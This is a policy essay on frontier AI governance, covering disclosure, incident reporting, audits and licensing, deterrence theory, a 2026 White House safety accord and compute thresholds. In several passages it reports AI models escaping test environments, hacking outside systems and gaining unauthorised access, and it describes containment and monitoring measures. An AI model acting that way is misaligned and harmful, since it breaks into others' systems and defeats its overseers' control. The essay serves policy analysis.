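# Governing Frontier AI Between Self-Certification and Binding Treaties: The Options and the Enforcement Capacity Each Requires

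## What lies between self-certification and a binding treaty?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. A general-purpose model is software that has learned patterns from very large amounts of data and can use them for many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code, answering scientific questions, and operating a computer on someone's behalf. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

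Only a few companies build frontier models. The American ones include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which all signed the voluntary White House accord described in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 30 September 2026). China has DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) cites independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the best Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest American ones. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of national AI programmes, no third country is on a credible path to frontier models of its own. For almost every government, then, the companies it might want to regulate are foreign.

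Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons), malfunctions (from a fabricated answer to an AI system that nobody can bring back under control) and systemic effects such as lost jobs. Rules on frontier AI mostly aim at severe cases of misuse and malfunction. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the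 control of its developer or user.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out SB 53, reports that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

### The options, from least to most demanding

Under self-certification, a company sets its own safety standard, checks itself against it and declares that it complies, with no legal penalty if it does not. The standard is usually part of a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Customers, business partners and the press still put some pressure on these companies, but *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares four settings for governing AI models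 in use, rates industry self-regulation the weakest. Some technical proofs of good conduct mean little until a trusted outsider certifies them, and pure self-regulation has no such outsider.

A binding treaty on frontier AI would be an agreement between states that creates duties under international law about how companies and governments develop the technology. Some proposals are modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Verifying compliance with a treaty differs from enforcing domestic rules because inspectors must check governments as well as companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes this point about controls built into chips, noting that domestic regulators and treaty inspectors need substantially different things from them.

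Between these ends lie four main options.

Disclosure is the lightest option. The state requires developers to publish certain information and penalises them if they publish nothing or publish falsehoods. Under SB 53, a large developer must write a safety framework, post it online and follow it, and must release a report with each new frontier model. This resembles self-certification in that the company still chooses most of the content, but a materially false statement about compliance now violates the law. Journalists, researchers and rivals can do much of the reading, which lowers the state's costs, but they cannot see whether the company's private test results match its public account.

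Incident reporting requires more enforcement capacity, because an authority has to receive the reports and act on them. An incident report notifies the authority that an AI system caused serious harm, came close to causing it or escaped its developer's control. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A 24-hour deadline achieves little if the office that receives the report cannot tell an emergency from a minor problem, or has no plan for responding.

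In an independent audit, an outside party examines whether a developer meets a stated standard. The state has to decide what the standard is, who may audit, what the auditor may see, and what happens after a bad finding. Private firms can do the audits, but the state itself must judge whether those firms do them well.

Licensing forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a model, until an authority approves it. A slow or understaffed agency therefore delays the company, which could carry on under the lighter options, and officials come under pressure to approve what they have not understood. They must also judge a model before it has been used in the world. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (2025) summarises a 2023 proposal by Anderljung and colleagues that follows much the same order, from voluntary standards and certification, through powers to detect and penalise violations,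 to licences.

The order is approximate, since a licence that officials grant without review requires less state capacity than a serious incident office. Governments also combine options. SB 53 pairs disclosure with incident reporting, and the EU AI Act, the European Union's general AI law, is also a mixture. Ziosi and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify" because companies design their own risk management and public bodies get some means of checking it. They add that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

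Three further tools can accompany any of these. Chip controls restrict who may obtain or run the specialised processors that frontier training needs. Liability law lets people harmed by an AI system recover money from its developer in court. Informal international coordination lets governments align their rules or share test results without a legal duty to do so. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a scheme that closely combines oversight with chip controls, in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky systems and a company that refuses cannot accumulate the chips.

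### What a state needs for a rule to bind

Enforcement capacity is a state's ability to make those subject to a rule comply with it. It has six parts, and an option can fail if the state lacks any one of them.

- Legal authority. A statute has to give some particular official the power to act. California's Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks SB 53. A minister who holds only a company's promise can send a disappointed letter.
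- Visibility, meaning the state's ability to learn what a developer is doing, including with models it has not released. A company might use a new model inside its own offices for months (internal deployment) without any outsider knowing. SB 53 therefore makes large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.
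- Technical skill. A test report is useful to an agency only if someone there can notice that the test was too easy. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a warning of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" in the United States, where government pay does not compete.
- Sanctions, the penalties a state can really impose, such as a fine or an order to withdraw a model.
- Independence, the ability to decide against a company when the evidence calls for it. An agency that learns everything it knows about a model from the developer's own engineers is badly placed, since the expertise firms offer comes, as *Law Proofing the Future* notes, entangled with self-interest.
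- Reach, the ability to apply rules to developers, chips and models outside the state's territory. If Britain fines a Californian company that has no staff or assets in Britain, it may never see the money. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI regulation, adds that very strict national rules might deny residents the technology without reducing the global risk much.

Legislatures can grant legal authority quickly, but the other parts of enforcement capacity take budgets, recruitment and time, so the text of a law is a poor guide to how well it binds. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) reached the same conclusion about misinformation law. In South Korea, police apprehended more people in 2024, the year a dedicated police task force began work. The timing doesn't show that the task force caused the increase, and the study has no systematic data on staffing or budgets, but the rise fits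 the general suspicion that enforcement depends more on investigators than on statutes.

### When does a fine deter?

The standard economic account treats a breach as a gamble. Bentham had the idea in the eighteenth century and Becker, in *Crime and Punishment*, revived it in the 1960s. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the version most useful here. Let *g* be what a company gains from breaking a rule, *f* the fine, and *p* the probability that the state detects the breach and collects. A company that cares only about money, and is indifferent to risk, commits the breach if *g* is greater than *p* × *f*. So a fine deters only if

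*p* × *f* > *g*, or equivalently *f* > *g* / *p*.

Suppose a developer can gain $20 million by skipping a required test and releasing its model a month early. If the fine is $1 million and the chance of paying it is 50%, the expected fine is $500,000, one fortieth of the gain, so the company skips the test. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed $40 million ($20 million / 0.5). If weaker detection cut the chance of paying to 10%, the fine would have to exceed $200 million.

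Even if the state caught every breach, a $1 million fine would still leave the company $19 million ahead. A fine of $1 million is the most California can seek for a single violation of SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. One episode may contain several violations, so the total could be higher. With a 50% chance of detection, it would take more than 40 violations to outweigh the gain in the example.

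Polinsky and Shavell would set the fine by the harm rather than the gain. If a breach does expected harm *h* and the chance of detection is *p*, a fine of *h* / *p* makes the company weigh the damage to others as if it were its own. Suppose skipping the test creates a one-in-ten chance of $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, so with a 50% chance of detection the fine should be $200 million. For larger catastrophes, the formula soon gives sums greater than the company's wealth, and raising the fine beyond that adds no deterrence because nobody could collect it.

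In the simplest version of the theory, the state should set the highest fine a violator can pay and inspect rarely, because inspectors cost money and raising the statutory fine does not. Polinsky and Shavell discuss several reasons why this goes wrong. One is that juries may hesitate to convict when the penalty looks excessive, so raising *f* lowers *p*. The calculation also leaves out everything a company cares about besides money, and the main rival account of enforcement starts from those other concerns.

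### Persuasion first, with something behind it

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1992) draws partly on Braithwaite's fieldwork with coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. Executives there cared about their reputations even when profits were not in danger, and nursing homes often agreed to costly improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. Other firms, or the same firms in another month, cut corners whenever they could. Firms that behave this way will exploit a regulator who only persuades, but a regulator who mostly punishes will insult the managers who meant to comply, teach the industry to fight every rule, and spend more time in court than on inspections.

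They propose that the regulator cooperate until the firm cheats, then punish it, then forgive it once it reforms. They arrange the punishments in a pyramid. The regulator starts at the broad base with persuasion. If that fails, it moves up to a warning letter, then a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally its permanent loss. Most cases should end near the bottom, because firms know the harsher penalties they would face if they kept cheating.

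The scheme fails without a credible last step. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Langbein and Kerwin showing that, where enforcement is a negotiation, a rational firm will often delay even when complying would cost less than the penalty, because it may get a cheaper deal by waiting. Delay loses that advantage only if the firm expects it to bring something worse. A credible threat also affects how other firms behave. An American official who had helped run price controls in the Second World War estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably comply, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. These figures are one man's impressions, but they suggest that the treatment of a few cheats can affect whether most firms comply.

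A final penalty can also be too drastic to be a credible threat. Their example is a broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air, which is politically impossible for an ordinary offence. An AI agency that could only ban a model outright would have the same difficulty punishing a late report if hundreds of millions of people used the model, so it would need smaller penalties as well.

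California has the opposite problem. SB 53 defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. On Ayres and Braithwaite's reasoning, this is a low pyramid of sanctions, which puts little pressure on companies to comply. They also describe a pyramid for a whole industry, which rises from self-regulation to detailed rules with automatic punishment. The prospect of a stricter law may move companies that a $1 million fine would not, if they believe the legislature would pass it.

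It is less clear how far to trust the theory. It rests partly on a study of 96 Australian agencies, in which one group of regulators held enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than others, and Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* offered the link between big powers and willing compliance as a tentative idea that needed fieldwork. His later summary, *responsive regulation*, cites more recent studies that support the theory. He also warns that money will corrupt the dealings between a regulator and an industry unless third parties take part, and that poor countries struggle to escalate against powerful corporations.

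Ayres and Braithwaite recommend relying on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and few industries fit that description better than frontier AI. But a regulator cannot respond to cheating it has not noticed. In a later version of the theory, which *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) applies to AI, Black and Baldwin set responsive regulators five tasks, beginning with detection and followed by responding, enforcing, assessing the results and modifying the approach. Escalation also assumes that the regulator and the firm will meet again. They usually will, since there are few developers and they release models often. But if a breach could kill dozens of people in a single incident, the state needs some power to stop the company beforehand rather than wait for the next round.

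## Do AI companies keep their voluntary safety promises?

At the federal level, the United States still relies mainly on self-certification. The latest example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the new term the same day.

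The text runs to one page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments, which concern companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking into systems their developers never meant them to enter.
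2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Recent incidents prompted the wording about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

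A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch at which the executives agreed the text, but their companies did not sign. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was the main author. He had the idea while talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before, and sent round a draft ahead of the lunch.

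The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the six companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board review is less firm. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

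An outsider could at least confirm that a company has hired an auditor. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet its commitment by signing a contract on December 31. The order of the dates is also odd, because the auditors are due to be hired a month before the companies must settle the standards, which they will write themselves.

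### The record since 2023

These companies have made similar promises before. In July 2023 seven AI developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks, to publish what their models could and could not do, and to guard the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model.)

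*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the public disclosures of all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

The rubric gives credit for conduct that a company has made public, so a zero for weight security could mean poor security, or good security that the company keeps private to avoid helping attackers. The scores therefore don't show that the companies broke about half their promises. A high score can also overstate how safely a company behaves. OpenAI scored highest on the 2023 commitments, but in September 2026 *The New York Times* reported that its executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began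 hacking outside systems (summarised in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The warnings may well have come after the period that Wang and colleagues scored, so the report doesn't refute their findings, but it does suggest that a good disclosure score gives a government little evidence of how a company acts when safety concerns conflict with a release date.

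The next set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more later. The commitments went further than the 2023 text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below limits it had set.

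It is easy to check whether companies published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, and the results were mixed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of the twenty signatories as having published one. xAI published a draft on time and said it would finish it within three months, but took about six.

The promise to stop is much harder to check. If a company never announces that it has crossed a limit, it might have stayed safely below the limit, set it high, or measured badly, and outsiders can't tell which. So there is almost no evidence on whether companies have kept the Seoul promise that matters most for preventing a catastrophe, and it would be wrong to count their silence as compliance or as breach.

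A later scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, tries to assess the substance of companies' safety work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked a panel of outside experts to grade eight companies on matters such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling much more capable systems. The panel used public documents and answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies, including Meta and xAI, a D or D-minus. These grades measure the companies against the panel's idea of good practice, not against their own promises, and the institute is hardly neutral. Still, the results broadly support Wang and colleagues' finding that companies under the same voluntary regime behave very differently. A government that relies on promises will get good conduct from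 some developers and much less from others, and those that do worse will face no penalty.

### What a company will do unforced

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence that AI companies keep their voluntary safety promises. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Midway through that pause, it also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

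*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the rules the company has adopted since. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually probe the containment for weaknesses. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release, staff must make a safety case (an evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough) and a review must take place.

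No law required any of this, and even eleven days without frontier training is a significant setback for a company in a close race. A regulator would have struggled to write rules this specific, let alone within weeks.

It is less clear how far the episode generalises. The September pause followed a containment failure. It covered training and evaluation but not the rest of the business. On 29 September, with the pause still in force, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make its AI more persistent and independent. The pause was also not entirely unforced, because OpenAI was already under pressure from courts and investors. It was facing a class action over its models' breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said he would delay selling shares to the public until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI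 can also relax the rules it made. Nobody outside the company has the power to object, and if it relaxed them quietly, it might be some time before anybody noticed.

### The case for leaving it to the companies

Speed is the most obvious advantage. The accord went from dinner-table conversation to signed text in about a week. Congress has moved more slowly. In early June 2026, two members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had a bipartisan draft bill in circulation, and OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). By the end of September, Duball reports, Congress was at an impasse.

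Another argument for relying on voluntary commitments is that the people who best understand a frontier model usually work for the company that trained it. Trump made a version of this argument when he told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". A government that accepts the argument avoids paying for a new agency and writing detailed rules that the next generation of models makes pointless.

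I think the best argument for self-certification is that voluntary practice can show legislators what is feasible, though this supports it only as a stage toward legislation. Companies were writing safety frameworks before any law required one, and California's SB 53 then made them compulsory for large developers. The accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

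Competitive pressure is the main reason to doubt that promises will hold until then. A safety measure that delays a release hurts the careful company immediately, while much of the benefit goes to the public and to rivals whose reputations would suffer in the same scandal. OpenAI openly allowed for this pressure when it revised its safety framework in April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that developer. Even with these limits, the strictness of OpenAI's promise depended partly on the least careful company at the frontier.

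The financial stakes have since grown. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus outlined how the company could reach a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, and he called the accord only "a start". His company nevertheless continues to compete, which is some evidence that individual restraint has limits.

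Self-chosen standards create a different problem, because a company can keep its promise and achieve nothing. Suppose a developer's minimum internal standard requires it to test whether a model can break out of a simulated network, and every existing model passes that test. The internal team, the auditor and the board committee would each truthfully report that the controls meet the standard. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking, or had promised, some of the accord's measures. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. These meetings could help if the more careful companies persuade the others to do more, but they could equally produce whatever standards the least willing member will accept.

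Voluntary commitments don't cover developers that decline to sign. Microsoft and Amazon both made the 2023 and 2024 commitments, but their absence from the 2026 accord shows that even past signatories can stay away. An American law would cover them without their consent. It would do less about foreign developers, which are hard to reach under every option. No Chinese company signed the White House accord, and of the four leading Chinese developers, only Zhipu AI signed at Seoul. If the best Chinese systems are three to eight months behind, a dangerous capability that American signatories withhold might be available elsewhere within a year.

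### What self-certification asks of the state

Self-certification needs less enforcement capacity than any other option, but somebody in government still has to record exactly what each company promised, ask on the due date whether it was done, and say publicly if it was not. The Super Intelligence Force could do this for the December and January deadlines with a handful of staff. Judging whether an internal standard is any good would take technical skill and access to test results, which would bring the state close to running an audit system.

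It also needs a law against lying, so that a company can be penalized for falsely claiming to have kept a promise even when breaking the promise carries no penalty. SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk and compliance, and the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers. Asked about misuse of frontier models, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it, and Duball notes that he left out the FTC.

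Even when safety promises are voluntary, officials need enough independence from AI companies to be willing to embarrass one that breaks them. Greg Brockman, who signed the voluntary safety pact for OpenAI, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The gift makes it harder to assume that the White House would be eager to announce that OpenAI had missed a deadline, though it doesn't show that anyone received favourable treatment.

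The threat of a strict law may do the most to make companies keep their promises. Suppose keeping a promise costs a company $50 million in delay, and a strict federal law would cost it $1 billion. If breaking the promise would raise the chance of that law by ten percentage points, the expected cost of the breach is $100 million, so the company keeps the promise. If Congress is so gridlocked that a breach would raise the chance by only one point, the expected cost is $10 million, and the company breaks it.

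A further difficulty is that a law would apply to all six signatories, not only the one that broke its promise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the breach raises the chance of a law by one percentage point and that the law would cost each company $1 billion. The expected cost to the six companies is then $60 million, which is more than the $50 million the offender saves. The industry as a whole would be better off if the promise were kept, but the offender would still break it because it bears only a sixth of the expected cost. A threat of regulation therefore works better if the signatories can monitor and punish one another, or if the government can target the offender with the stricter rule.

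The threat of federal regulation currently looks weak. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the accord, Trump promised he would "never stifle" the technology, and the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. A federal law also wouldn't worry every company, since OpenAI has offered to help write one. But in a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. I suspect that most of the pressure on companies comes from state legislatures and the courts for now, so the value of a promise made to the White House depends on the laws that California and New York are willing to pass.

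## Which developers should the rules cover, and how can a government find them?

The White House accord covers the six companies whose executives signed it. A mandatory rule doesn't depend on signatures, so the legislature has to write a test for which developers it covers. Without one, every student who adapts a chatbot for a class project would have to report incidents, and an office that expected a dozen careful reports would receive thousands of useless ones. The test is even more necessary for audits and licences, which require more government work for each company covered. According to *Trust but Verify*, the choice of companies is among the early decisions on SB 53 that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

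Legislators can decide which developers to cover based on the computation used to train a model, the size of the company, or the capabilities a model shows in testing. They can also apply the duties to the company as a whole, so that less depends on which of its models qualify.

### The thresholds in force

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

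The American state laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a company can't avoid those duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

The laws also differ in which stages of training they count. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining), then improve it through further stages, including reinforcement learning, that are together called post-training. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A recital in the EU act counts everything meant to improve the model before deployment, including synthetic data generation, in which one model writes material for training another. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic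 data. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 3 × 10²⁵ for generating synthetic data, the total under the EU method is 1.1 × 10²⁶. In California, the developer could argue that the total is 8 × 10²⁵ and that its model is therefore below the threshold.

### Counting operations

A simple rule gives a good estimate of the computation in pretraining:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

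Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Predicting each token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than three times the EU line and about a third of the American one. A developer with no larger model would have to notify the European Commission, but California's frontier rules would not apply to it, whatever its revenue. A model of the same size would need about 83 trillion training tokens to cross the American line in pretraining alone.

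Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, the formula should include only the parameters in use. If the 200 billion were the active part of a model with a trillion parameters, using the full trillion would overstate the computation fivefold. The formula also leaves out post-training computation, which can be large and has to be added separately.

### Compute as a first filter

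*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the main defence of this kind of threshold. Training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, a developer can calculate it before training begins, and an outsider can check it. Heim and Koessler recommend using it as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should trigger notification and closer scrutiny, and the results, together with other evidence, should determine what the developer must do. If the model proves harmless, the developer will have had to do some paperwork and perhaps a round of tests.

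Compute thresholds also have administrative advantages. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers, since the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Caputo (2025) points out that when progress came mainly from bigger pretraining runs, regulators could roughly predict the next model's capabilities from the resources going into it, but warns that this period of predictability may be ending.

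Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold in law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her description of such thresholds as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", and describes three ways a capable model can stay under one. Its developer can train it on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation), which takes much less computation. Someone can fine-tune an existing model for a dangerous purpose, typically with less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining. Or a user can let the model compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total.

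*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) finds a serious problem with compute thresholds, since heavy computing at the time of use might make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. This effect has limits, because a model of GPT-4's generation probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation without much more research. But legislators can't easily fix the problem by counting computation during use toward the threshold, because the same model would then be above it for one customer and below it for another.

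### What happens to a fixed line

Evidence from December 2026 makes Hooker's objection much more concrete. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. That figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

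"Most" allows for exceptions, and one commenter in that discussion, Vladimir Nesov, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, which requires only one qualifying model. But a duty that applies to each new frontier model doesn't cover a model below 10²⁶, even if it is among the best in the world. The European threshold of 10²⁵ is better at catching such models, because a model can be well under 10²⁶ and still far above 10²⁵.

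A fixed compute threshold may not work well for long. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models that had taken different tests on a single scale of ability and used it to estimate that training methods become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations to train would fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months, and would take 10²⁶ / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years.

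These estimates are uncertain, and the rate matters a lot. With threefold gains a year, the figure after two years would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, which the EU rules would still just cover. At either rate, a developer well behind the frontier can eventually build the kind of model that once worried the legislature without crossing its threshold.

Meanwhile, the number of models above the line is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Kaplan's disclosure suggests such forecasts could be too high, if other developers have also been building more capable models with less compute. Still, a regulator with a fixed line could supervise dozens of unremarkable models while missing an efficient, dangerous one below it.

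One remedy is a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least, say, a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that such a rule would add a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This keeps the workload manageable but makes the second problem worse, because the threshold rises as the largest runs grow, and models with a given dangerous capability drop out of the rules even sooner. A relative threshold suits a government that worries about the unknown abilities of the newest models, but one that worries about a particular ability, such as help with a biological weapon, needs a threshold that falls as methods improve.

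Somebody therefore needs the power to change the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can amend the EU thresholds itself to reflect better algorithms and hardware, while California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The California legislature would still have to change the number. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses a further difficulty for federal agencies. American courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes as they once did, so an agency that stretched an old definition to cover a new kind of model might lose in court. If Congress wants a definition that keeps up with the technology, it should say plainly who may update it and on what grounds.

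An Anthropic-written bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations was circulating in Congress by October 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objects that it would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, and that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* adds that leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Two days later, Kaplan's article showed that several leading models used far less than that. Sacks is right that a low threshold will cover more and more small firms, but a high one would have missed most of Anthropic's own models in 2026. Adding a test of company size would meet much of his objection without raising the compute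 threshold.

### Measuring what a model can do

A government concerned about dangerous abilities could test for them directly. The EU act already takes a step in this direction by defining high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models and using the compute figure to presume that a model has them. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to go further and have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, write and update a definition based on capabilities.

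Testing models for dangerous capabilities takes a lot of work. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a demanding test for biological weapons capability could run. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and assessors measure how much the model raises their success rate. The test requires recruits, specialists who know which steps matter, and a safe place to run it.

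Tests of software and research ability need skilled people too, because somebody must do each task by hand to establish how hard it is. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. An agency that wanted three people to attempt each of twenty tasks of that length would have to pay for about 1,600 hours of expert labour, and the tasks might be too easy for the next generation of models. Kinniment and colleagues work at METR, one of the most experienced evaluators, and they conclude that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

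A coverage test has to show that a model is *below* a line, which is especially difficult. Failing a hard test is some evidence of that, but once models pass nearly every test, there is little left to set an upper limit. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* raises this problem about companies' own safety decisions. Developers usually want high scores, but one that could avoid regulation with a low score would have good reason to test its model lazily. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role policymakers expect.

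The agency must also decide whether to keep its test questions secret. If it publishes them, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and questions on dangerous subjects may serve as a guide to misuse. If it keeps them secret, a company can't predict whether the law will apply to its next model and can hardly contest the result. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House is not publicly releasing its framework for evaluating frontier capabilities. Secret questions are easier to accept when the results determine which developers to examine more closely than when they determine which to punish.

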